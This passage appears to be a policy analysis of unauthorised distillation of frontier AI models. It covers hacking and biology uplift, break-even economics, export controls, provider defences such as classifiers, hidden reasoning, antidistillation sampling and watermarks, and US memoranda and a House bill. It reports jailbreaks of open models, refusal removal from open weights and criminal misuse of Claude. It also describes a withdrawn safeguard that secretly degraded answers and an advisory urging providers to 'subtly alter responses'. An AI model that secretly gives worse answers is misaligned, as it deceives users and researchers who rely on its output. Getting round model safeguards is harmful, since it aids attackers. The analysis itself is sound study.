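Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it. Marginal uplift is more useful for judging distillation. It measures how much a model adds to someone's ability to do harm beyond what is already available to them.

Suppose an American model scores 90 on a hacking test, and the best open-weight model built without distillation scores 70. A Chinese company distils the American model and releases a student that scores 78. Attackers could already download a model that scores 70, so distillation has added 8 points to what they can get. If the Chinese company could have reached 74 through its own training, distillation has added only 4.

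How much an eight-point difference matters depends on the score an attack requires. If breaking into a typical small company takes a score of 75, the student makes that attack possible for people who couldn't do it before. If it takes 60, they could already do it, and if it takes 85, they still can't.

The points can also be converted into time. If undistilled open models improve by 2 points a month, distillation has given attackers the student's level of skill four months early. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. Losing four months would be serious because the whole gap is only four to seven months.

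The same calculation isn't possible with real scores. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by about 8 points on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.2 comes from another company accused of distillation, so its 24.4% can't be treated as the score of an undistilled model. Nobody knows what Kimi K3 would have scored without training on American models' outputs, either. One of the questions Sokhansanj thinks CAISI should study is whether open-weight models that are already available can provide the same uplift.

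Scores also don't measure cost. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, on tasks that both could solve every time. With $1,000, an attacker could complete about 65 such tasks with Opus and 163 with GLM-5.2. A cheaper model with the same skill lets people attack more targets, which could be an important harm. But GLM-5.2's lower cost may be due as much to Zhipu's engineering and pricing as to distillation.

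Attackers can sometimes misuse the American models too. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who used Claude to steal more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. In other attacks by the same group, someone used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Because Claude's safeguards don't always work, an open model gives attackers less additional help than it otherwise would. But Anthropic found these users and banned them, and it says none of the hacking cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger protections.

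### Biology

There is less public evidence about biology. According to a CNAS report summarised in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. The score doesn't show whether R1 got its knowledge through distillation, because a model can also learn a lot of virology from scientific papers.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory skill, so a good score on a written test is weaker evidence of real danger than a working exploit. Anthropic calls this kind of testing ambiguous evidence of dangerous biological uses, and doesn't claim that its own cases of biological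 misuse show an imminent threat.

### After the weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor everyone who uses them, ban dangerous users or take the model back. AISI points out that people can also remove many of the model's refusals, so even good safety training gives limited protection. The risk from open weights is the best-supported part of Anthropic's warning, but it applies to any capable open-weight model, even if its developer never distilled anything. It applies less to a distilled model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can still filter requests and close accounts.

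Monitoring can limit the damage from misuse, but it doesn't always prevent it. Anthropic found that hackers it links to Russian espionage had used Claude to target more than 20 organisations, and banned them. If the hackers had been running GLM-5.3 on their own computers, no AI company would have seen what they were doing.

Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak the open model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show criminal interest, but they are weak evidence of successful attacks.

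Defenders also use these models. In July, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to help stop the attack. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that a Chinese model was useful because American models' restrictions hindered the defenders. The incident shows that defenders can need a model that will handle attack code, even though handling it counts against the model in a safety test. One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

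## Does distillation undercut investment and export controls?

Distillation can reduce what developers earn from their models and help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Both harms are plausible even if the distilled model is safe. But American developers take customers from one another so quickly that nobody can say how much distillation adds to their losses. Weaker export controls are a harm mainly to people who want the United States to stay ahead.

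### When a model stops paying for itself

Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model, which then earns $150 million a month after running costs. The company would break even after 6.7 months. If a distilled rival appears after four months and halves those earnings, the company will have made $600 million and will need another 5.3 months to make the remaining $400 million, so it breaks even after 9.3 months instead. If newer models replace this one after eight months, the company will not have recovered its full investment.

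The company's total earnings are

earnings = m × [t + (1 − s)(L − t)]

where m is the monthly earnings, t the month in which the rival arrives, s the share of earnings it takes and L the model's life in months. Small changes to these assumptions reverse the result:

| Case | Total earnings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No distilled rival, eight-month life | $1,200 million | +$200 million |
| Rival takes half after month four | $900 million | −$100 million |
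| Rival takes half, but only after month six | $1,050 million | +$50 million |
| Rival takes a quarter after month four | $1,050 million | +$50 million |
| Rival takes half after month four, but the model lasts 12 months | $1,200 million | +$200 million |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the investment still pays if the rival arrives after 5.3 months or takes less than a third of the earnings, or if the model lasts longer than 9.3 months.

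The example also treats everything the rival takes as a result of distillation. Without distilling, the rival might still have launched a slightly worse model at the same time and taken 40% of the earnings. The developer would then have lost $40 million anyway, so distillation would account for only $60 million of the $100 million loss.

### Returns and prices in 2025 and 2026

A model can fail to pay for itself for reasons other than distillation. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its main model, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the money. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short life to competition from models such as Google's Gemini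 3 Pro. They add that the research also contributes to later models, so a loss on one model doesn't make it a bad investment.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from other companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Some of those companies are American, so these figures don't measure the damage from distillation. They do suggest that the eight-month life in the example is realistic, and that it could matter a great deal whether a rival arrives a few months earlier or later.

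Prices don't point clearly to distillation either. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its competitors in July 2026. The last column shows the cost of running the same set of tests on each model, which allows for the fact that some models write much longer answers than others:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests |
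|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 undercut the best American models, but xAI's Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker American model, cost about a quarter as much as Kimi. Distillation reduces the cost of developing a model but not the cost of running it. Publishing the weights probably does more to lower prices, because any company with suitable chips can then offer the model for little more than its running costs, whether or not the developer used distillation.

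American companies hold prices down too. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that they were heavily subsidising their cheaper subscriptions.

### Who has lost customers?

Chinese models have gained users quickly. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, 62% in January 2026 and 23% in July 2026. In the week ending 22 November, the six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion tokens and the three American models handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

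These figures exaggerate the loss. The four American companies' traffic on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even as their share fell. OpenRouter's data also leaves out the companies' own apps and most direct sales. The figures count tokens, not revenue, and Yicai Global says Chinese developers struggle to make money from their lead in traffic because customers still pay for rival models on high-value tasks. In March, Axios cited data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic received most of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracks.

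Investors seem to have thought Kimi K3 threatened other Chinese companies most. Between 15 and 17 July, around its release, shares in Zhipu fell 35% and shares in MiniMax 17%. Futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Other news moved markets on those days, so Taboga doesn't treat the falls as effects of the release. But Zhipu and MiniMax are themselves accused of distillation and sell much the same products as Moonshot.

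Investment has not stopped either. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies to spend about $325 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Investment might have been higher without distillation, but a severe loss of investor confidence should have been visible by now.

### Who gains from cheaper models?

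Some of the revenue a developer loses is money its customers save. The American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*.

American companies also build products on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, trained its Composer 2 model from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, and cost a tenth as much per input token. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* cites Cursor as saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. Cursor competes with Anthropic and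 OpenAI but also depends on their models, so an open alternative gives it some bargaining power. If Moonshot improved Kimi by distilling Claude, as Anthropic says, some of the benefit has gone to one of Anthropic's American competitors.

Researchers benefit as well. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) argues that distillation lets universities and start-ups build strong reasoning models without huge computing clusters. This is a good reason not to restrict the technique, but a weaker defence of unauthorised distillation, because researchers can often use open-weight models as teachers instead.

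Sokhansanj worries that if the law gave developers broad new rights over their models' outputs, frontier companies could keep learning from everyone else's work while stopping others from learning from theirs. That would concentrate AI capabilities and economic power. Among companies, the market for models isn't very concentrated today. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, scores it at about 500 by company, on a scale where 10,000 means a single supplier. By country, the score is above 5,000, the level that two countries with equal shares would produce. Sokhansanj's concern is therefore about what new rights could do to a market that is now competitive, partly because of Chinese open models.

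The developers' best reply is that distillation could itself concentrate power. If copying makes it impossible to earn a return on a frontier model, only companies with other large businesses, such as Google, Meta and Alibaba, will still be able to afford to build one. Taboga's share-price data fit this argument. Alibaba's shares fell less than 1% after Kimi K3's release, while those of Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend much more on selling models, fell sharply.

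Zhang and colleagues give the developers some further support. A company may invest too much in improving its model, because taking customers from rivals benefits the company but not society. But users also gain more from the improvement than they pay for, so the company may invest too little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the first effect is only about three quarters as large as the second, so developers already invest less than would be best for everyone. They also calculate that a smaller gap between closed and open models would increase the shortfall. If distillation narrows that gap, customers could get cheaper models now but later have worse models than they would have otherwise.

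That calculation includes profits and benefits to users, but not the danger of developing AI too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each gain from being first but bear only part of the risk their speed creates. In the model, three competing companies go through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a shared limit on research would extend it to 69 months. If every company immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the safer pace.

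Distillation is far from that ideal, because it happens after a model's release and the American companies keep their methods secret. Still, Gan's result means that a smaller reward for leading isn't necessarily bad for society.

### Does distillation hide the effect of chip limits?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely to preserve its lead. The US has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Critics can cite that small gap as proof that the restrictions have failed.

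Anthropic argued in February that this conclusion is wrong. Its case has three steps:

1. Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models.
2. People who don't know this credit the progress to Chinese innovation, and conclude that chip limits don't work.
3. Distillation on a large scale itself requires advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits distillation.

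DeepSeek's R1 illustrates the second step. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025 as investors reconsidered how many chips AI would need. But if the OpenAI answers in the base model's training data helped, OpenAI had paid part of the cost of producing R1's abilities, and the $5.6 million didn't include that part.

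The third step is only partly right. Extracting answers from Claude takes few advanced chips in China, because Claude runs on chips elsewhere. CNAS counts this as an advantage of distillation, since it frees Chinese companies' scarce computing power for other work. Training on the answers doesn't take much computing power either. Alibaba's exchanges hold, by a rough estimate, 5% as many tokens as the main training run of DeepSeek's V3, so training a model of V3's size on all of them would take about 5% as much computing power. A company mainly needs chips to build a base model good enough to learn from the answers, to improve it with reinforcement learning, and to serve customers.

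Chip limits can therefore still work when companies distil, though distillation can weaken them a great deal. Suppose a Chinese company has 10% of an American rival's computing power but, thanks to distillation, performs as if it had 30%. Tighter limits that halved its chips would cut that 30% to 15%, and losing access to American models as well would cut it to 5%.

Anthropic's argument could become impossible to disprove, however. If China falls behind, the limits are working, and if China catches up, distillation is to blame. A fair test has to compare it with other explanations for the small gap:

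| Explanation | What should slow Chinese companies down | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation made up for missing chips | Losing access to American models | Z.AI's delay, which also had other causes |
| Companies got restricted chips anyway | Losing smuggled chips and overseas data centres | Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad for Kimi K3, and expects much slower releases without overseas computing |
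| Companies learned to do more with fewer chips | Neither, or not by much | R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples, though not without any American outputs |

All three are probably true to some extent. The second suggests that the United States has enforced its limits poorly, but also that chips matter. Critics who say the limits have failed also need to estimate how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips, since they might have caught up or taken the lead.

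The next year should provide better evidence, because American companies have tightened access to their models and a new chip rule took effect in November. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors under this combined pressure. If nine months is the whole gap, it is only about two months more than the average since 2023. The effects of the two measures will be hard to separate, since both arrived at almost the same time.

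Chip shortages may limit Chinese companies' sales even when their models are good. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Taboga. Such shortages give American developers some protection against a distilled rival, but less once the rival publishes its weights, because cloud companies with plenty of chips can then serve the model.

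### Is a smaller American lead a harm?

An investor who loses money to a rival's distilled model is worse off regardless of anyone's view of China. Export controls are a means to an end, so whether weakening them is a harm depends on whether one supports that end. If a distilled model brings China three months closer to the United States, that is a loss to someone who wants to preserve the American lead, but a hospital in Brazil that gets a better free model may consider it a gain.

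Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, make a strong case for preserving the American lead. They expect AI to speed up AI research, which could let a country slightly ahead pull further away, and they cite evidence that the Chinese military is adopting DeepSeek's models. Anyone who fears what the Chinese government would do with the most capable AI has good reason to count a smaller American lead as a serious harm. But a decisive American advantage would worry people who don't trust the United States with it. Others would accept limits on military uses but not want to hold back Chinese companies in general.

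Anthropic also argues that distillation misleads observers, and people on both sides have reason to care about this. Wildeford and Bearman compare the risk to the Cold War "missile gap," when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in long-range missiles. If distillation makes Chinese companies look more self-sufficient than they are, supporters of chip limits may abandon a policy that works, and the same mistake may start an arms race that others want to avoid.

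## What can AI companies do themselves, and who pays for it?

AI companies can make unauthorised distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop it while they sell their models' answers to the public. Anthropic estimates that its newest defences have cut the reasoning distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. It gives up sales to achieve this, and its honest customers have to deal with identity checks, wrongly blocked requests and software that needs rewriting.

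### Keeping distillers out

A provider can ask customers to prove who they are. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone opening 20,000 accounts at once would need 20,000 IDs.

Strict checks on everyone would drive honest customers away, so providers concentrate on the riskiest routes to access. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most. The extra paperwork falls partly on students and small companies, the customers with the least time and money for it.

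Providers can also look for unusual account activity. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for heavy use of a cheap subscription, new accounts that immediately hit their limits, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular could show all three signs, so links between accounts, such as a shared payment method, are better evidence.

Attackers soon replace banned accounts, but fast bans still limit how much each account can collect. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). An account collecting outputs at a steady rate gets about 1% as much in two hours as it would in a week.

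### Hiding the reasoning

The main providers now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. OpenAI has done this since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Google and Anthropic followed in May 2025. Without the full trace, it can be harder for developers to find out why a model went wrong.

Claude's reasoning still has to travel back and forth in encrypted form. A developer's software receives it in "thinking blocks" and returns them with the next request so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a new restriction that stops developers from changing the earlier messages, instructions or tools that produced a block. On several models, the restriction applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

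Anthropic acknowledges that such changes have legitimate uses. Software that runs long tasks often shortens old messages to save space, inserts reminders or switches tools halfway through. Such software now gets an error unless the developer chooses to discard the affected blocks. If they are discarded, Claude works without its earlier reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens it uses.

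Anthropic offers tools for the most common edits, and users of its own products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, don't have to do anything. Outside developers therefore have to do the work, including some who compete with Claude Code.

### Blocking suspicious requests

Anthropic also uses two-stage classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary ones, to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. In such systems, a first check that takes little compute usually covers every request, and a second that takes more compute rechecks the ones it flags. If the first check wrongly flags 2% of innocent requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%. 许 reports that Anthropic puts its own rate below 0.1%.

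Even such a low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 100,000 are distillation, and its classifier catches 90% of those. It flags 90,000 distillation requests, but also 0.1% of the other 99.9 million, or 99,900 innocent ones. In general,

share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of requests that are distillation, d the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-positive rate. With d at 90%, the result depends heavily on the other two:

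| Distillation's share of requests | False-positive rate | Distillation requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90,000 | 9,990 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |

A provider can identify distillers much more accurately by judging accounts rather than single requests. Over 10,000 requests, an innocent account would trigger about ten false alarms, while a distiller's account would trigger about 9,000 alarms. If false alarms were random, a provider that acted only after several hundred alarms would rarely confuse the two. But false alarms probably cluster on customers whose honest work looks like distillation, such as a company that tests models by sending them thousands of hard problems.

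Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive. The charge applies only to safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so innocent customers rarely pay it. A customer that sends a million requests at two cents each would pay at most about $20 for wrongly blocked requests, out of a bill of $20,000.

Interruptions could be a bigger burden on customers. If a programming task takes 200 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the task has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's rate is lower than that, and software can often recover from a blocked request, but even a low false-alarm rate per request can interrupt many long tasks.

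### How much do Anthropic's defences achieve?

The reduction of 90% to 99% applies to Claude's reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Distillers can still collect ordinary answers and summaries. In Anthropic's own programming test, a student model trained on summaries did only moderately worse than one trained on full reasoning traces.

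A 99% cut in the tokens a distiller can extract would hinder it far more than a 90% cut. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes roughly 4 billion tokens. A distiller extracting 10 billion reasoning tokens a month could collect that many in 12 days. After a 90% cut it would need four months, which is slow but still useful. After a 99% cut it would need more than three years, and the teacher model would be long out of date.

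Radar Digital points out that the figure is Anthropic's own estimate, which nobody has independently checked. It also covers only the distillers Anthropic has identified. Suppose they used to extract 100 million tokens a day and now extract 5 million, but another 15 million now leak through accounts Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic would report a 95% reduction when the real reduction was 80%.

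Anthropic also admits that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat all the new defences together, and doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

OpenAI and Google have also reported successes, but their claims are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Google described stopping one campaign, but outsiders can't infer from that how often its defences fail. OpenAI's experiment with summaries measured the value of hiding traces, not how well OpenAI hides them.

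The defences have cost Anthropic what it calls a meaningful amount of revenue, because it turned away paying distillers who wanted trillions of tokens. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, a trillion output tokens would have brought in $25 million. The loss per trillion was probably smaller, since many of the tokens would have been input tokens, which are cheaper, and Anthropic saved the cost of producing the answers.

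### Answers that teach less

Another approach is to change the model's answers so that people can still use them but a student model learns less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* introduced one such method in 2025. As *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) explains, the provider wants words that the teacher model would plausibly have written anyway but that make poor training data. It changes the probability of each possible next token as follows:

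new probability ∝ p^(1/τ) × exp(λΔ)

Here p is the token's original probability, τ is the temperature, λ is how strongly the provider intervenes, and Δ is how much the token would harm a student model trained on it.

A training step on a token moves the student's weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. If g is that direction and ∇L is the direction in which the student's error on some test rises fastest, the provider can estimate Δ as ∇L · g. A positive Δ means that training on the token would make the student worse. The provider can't see the rival's student, so it does the calculation on a small model of its own.

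Take the coffee sentence again, at τ = 1, and suppose that Δ is 0 for "cup" and 1 for the other two words:

| λ | cup | mug | shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% |

Replacing a model's first choice of word with its second is harmless when "mug" replaces "cup", but it can introduce an error in a proof or a program. A low λ therefore gives little protection, while a high one makes the answer worse for everyone who receives it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that checking the final answers isn't enough, because the reasoning must also remain fluent and usable. The method is also expensive, since the provider has to run the second model while the first one writes.

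*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead tests rewriting finished traces while keeping the information readers want. A 32-billion-parameter student model trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.9% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 54.2% for one trained on the originals. The difference is about two problems out of 30, so the rewriting weakened distillation but did not come close to preventing it.

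Even that protection may not last. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, in tests on small models, that reinforcement learning can undo such defences. Chinese companies already use reinforcement learning heavily. Much of this research also assumes that the provider shows its full reasoning traces, which the main closed providers no longer do.

Watermarks are meant to provide evidence of distillation after it happens. In a common design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the model slightly favours the green ones. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 will be green, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that average, which is almost certainly not chance.

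A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a weaker preference for the same green tokens. If it chooses them 51% of the time, the provider needs 100,000 tokens of the student's output to detect the watermark as confidently as it could from 1,000 tokens of the teacher's. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta detected such traces even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked.

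A fingerprint works similarly, but the provider plants an unusual response to a particular prompt and later checks whether the student repeats it. Either method could give outsiders better evidence of distillation than a model calling itself Claude. But watermarked answers end up on public web pages, so a faint trace wouldn't prove that a company had used false accounts. Watermarks are also weaker in code, where there are often few good choices for the next token.

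### Secretly worse answers

Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and abandoned it the next day. The safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 also had a safeguard against distillation attempts, but users could see when that one intervened.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original description of the hidden safeguard. Anthropic would make Fable less effective, for example by rewriting the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, instead of switching to another model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (30,000 of every 100 million requests), from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

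Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document but didn't plan to tell users when the safeguard affected them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Lambert called this "appalling", and critics worried that academics could no longer test the model properly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers also objected to paying for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, notes that Anthropic later described foreign adversaries as the main target.

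Anthropic apologised and called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time, and Anthropic had wanted to release Fable quickly. It added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower, with fewer false positives. Under the revised policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), app users get an answer from a weaker Opus model and a notice saying so, while software developers get a refusal with a reason.

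The visible safeguards also made many mistakes. The writer at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable switched to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in one widely used index, mostly science questions. But because the switches were visible, another testing company, Vals AI, could publish separate scores with and without Opus's answers, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had secretly degraded the answers.

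Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in their September advisory that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. This recommendation is narrower than Anthropic's policy, because it targets suspected distillers rather than anyone working on a certain subject. The case for secrecy is also stronger here, because a distiller who sees a refusal can discard it and try again, but may train on a bad answer without noticing.

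However, secrecy is likely to work worst against the biggest distillers. According to the same advisory, Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. An ordinary customer has no such system and may use the faulty program. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the risk of detection as part of designing such alterations.

If a provider altered every flagged answer in the base-rate example, 99,900 innocent requests would get worse answers, and the people who sent them would not know to complain. Some of the other 90,000 altered answers could also reach innocent people, because Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' questions to Claude.

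Hiding or summarising a trace avoids most of these problems because it leaves the answer correct. Secretly giving wrong answers is much harder to justify, and a provider would need strong evidence about the whole account, not just one suspicious request.

### Do distillers simply go elsewhere?

When one company improves its defences, distillers can move to another, as Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models suggests. The American agencies say Chinese companies' software automatically switches routes when a provider blocks it. Distillers can also move to a less protected model from the same company, as Zhipu allegedly did.

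How much blocking hurts a distiller depends on the next-best model it can train on. Suppose a distiller values Claude's answers at 100, a rival closed model's at 90 and the best open-weight model's at 60. If only Anthropic blocks the distiller, it switches to the rival's model and loses 10. If only the rival blocks it, it keeps using Claude and loses nothing. If both block it, it has to use the open-weight model and loses 40, four times as much as when Anthropic acts alone.

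Each company has a reason to leave defence against distillation to others. According to 许, Anthropic said that incentives in the industry often favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A company that blocks them may also lose their business to a competitor. Anthropic has urged other developers, cloud platforms and companies that run models to build defences too.

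Companies can also share what they know about false accounts, within the limits of competition and privacy law. Anthropic says it gives technical details to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies also want services that resell access to many models to take part, because a campaign spread across five providers may look like ordinary traffic to each.

It would be good if some distillers switched to open-weight models whose licences allow distillation. They would no longer need false accounts, and AI companies would not have to check students' IDs to keep distillers out. The switch would solve the fraud problem, but it would do little to address concerns about how capable Chinese models become.

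## What have governments done so far?

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no law specifically about distillation. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to help AI companies defend themselves, and members of Congress have proposed sanctions, official guidance and an antitrust exemption. The toughest restrictions now in force are on chips, and they apply to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. China's government encourages distillation and has threatened countermeasures.

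### The White House memoranda

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). In it he accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models (ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*).

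Kratsios directed his memorandum, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, at "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). That wording does not cover a company that distils its own model, or an open-weight model whose licence allows it. It is less clear whether the wording covers a start-up that distils Claude under its own name, because the start-up breaks Anthropic's terms but hides nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of adversarial distillation leaves the same case unclear.

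Kratsios promised that the government would help American developers share information with each other, detect distillation and find ways to hold distillers accountable, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). NSTM-4 is a memorandum to agencies, so it can't create a crime or fine anyone. IAPS argued that it needed specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and advanced chips.

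In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI from threats that include "malicious distillation attacks". The agencies may share intelligence, help vet staff, test the companies' defences with them and do security research that the companies can't do alone.

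The deadline was October at the latest. The memorandum defines eleven terms, but "malicious distillation attack" isn't one of them, so the agencies must decide for themselves which customers to help companies keep out.

### What the House bill would forbid

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. According to its long title, the bill aims to stop foreign adversaries from threatening national security by "extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models".

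The word "theft" appears only in the short title. The conduct that the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) targets is a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
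- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop or train another model.

Any one item is enough to meet the federal definition, so the third makes each company's terms of service part of that definition. If Anthropic dropped its ban on training competitors, a customer who openly trained a competing model on Claude's outputs would no longer be committing an attack.

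The government could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and timing, their focus on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same clues to identify the companies it accused.

The sanctions would apply only to an "entity of concern". Any foreign company qualifies if its headquarters or its parent's headquarters are in China or Russia, or if such a company controls it. The Secretary of State could add other countries from a list of those under American arms embargoes. But a foreign company from anywhere else also qualifies if it conducts a model extraction attack, so the bill covers much more than Chinese companies:

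| Case | Model extraction attack? | Could sanctions follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains a model on Claude's answers, using false accounts | Yes | Yes |
| A French start-up does so under its own name, against Anthropic's terms | Yes | Yes |
| An American start-up does the same | Yes | No, because it isn't foreign |
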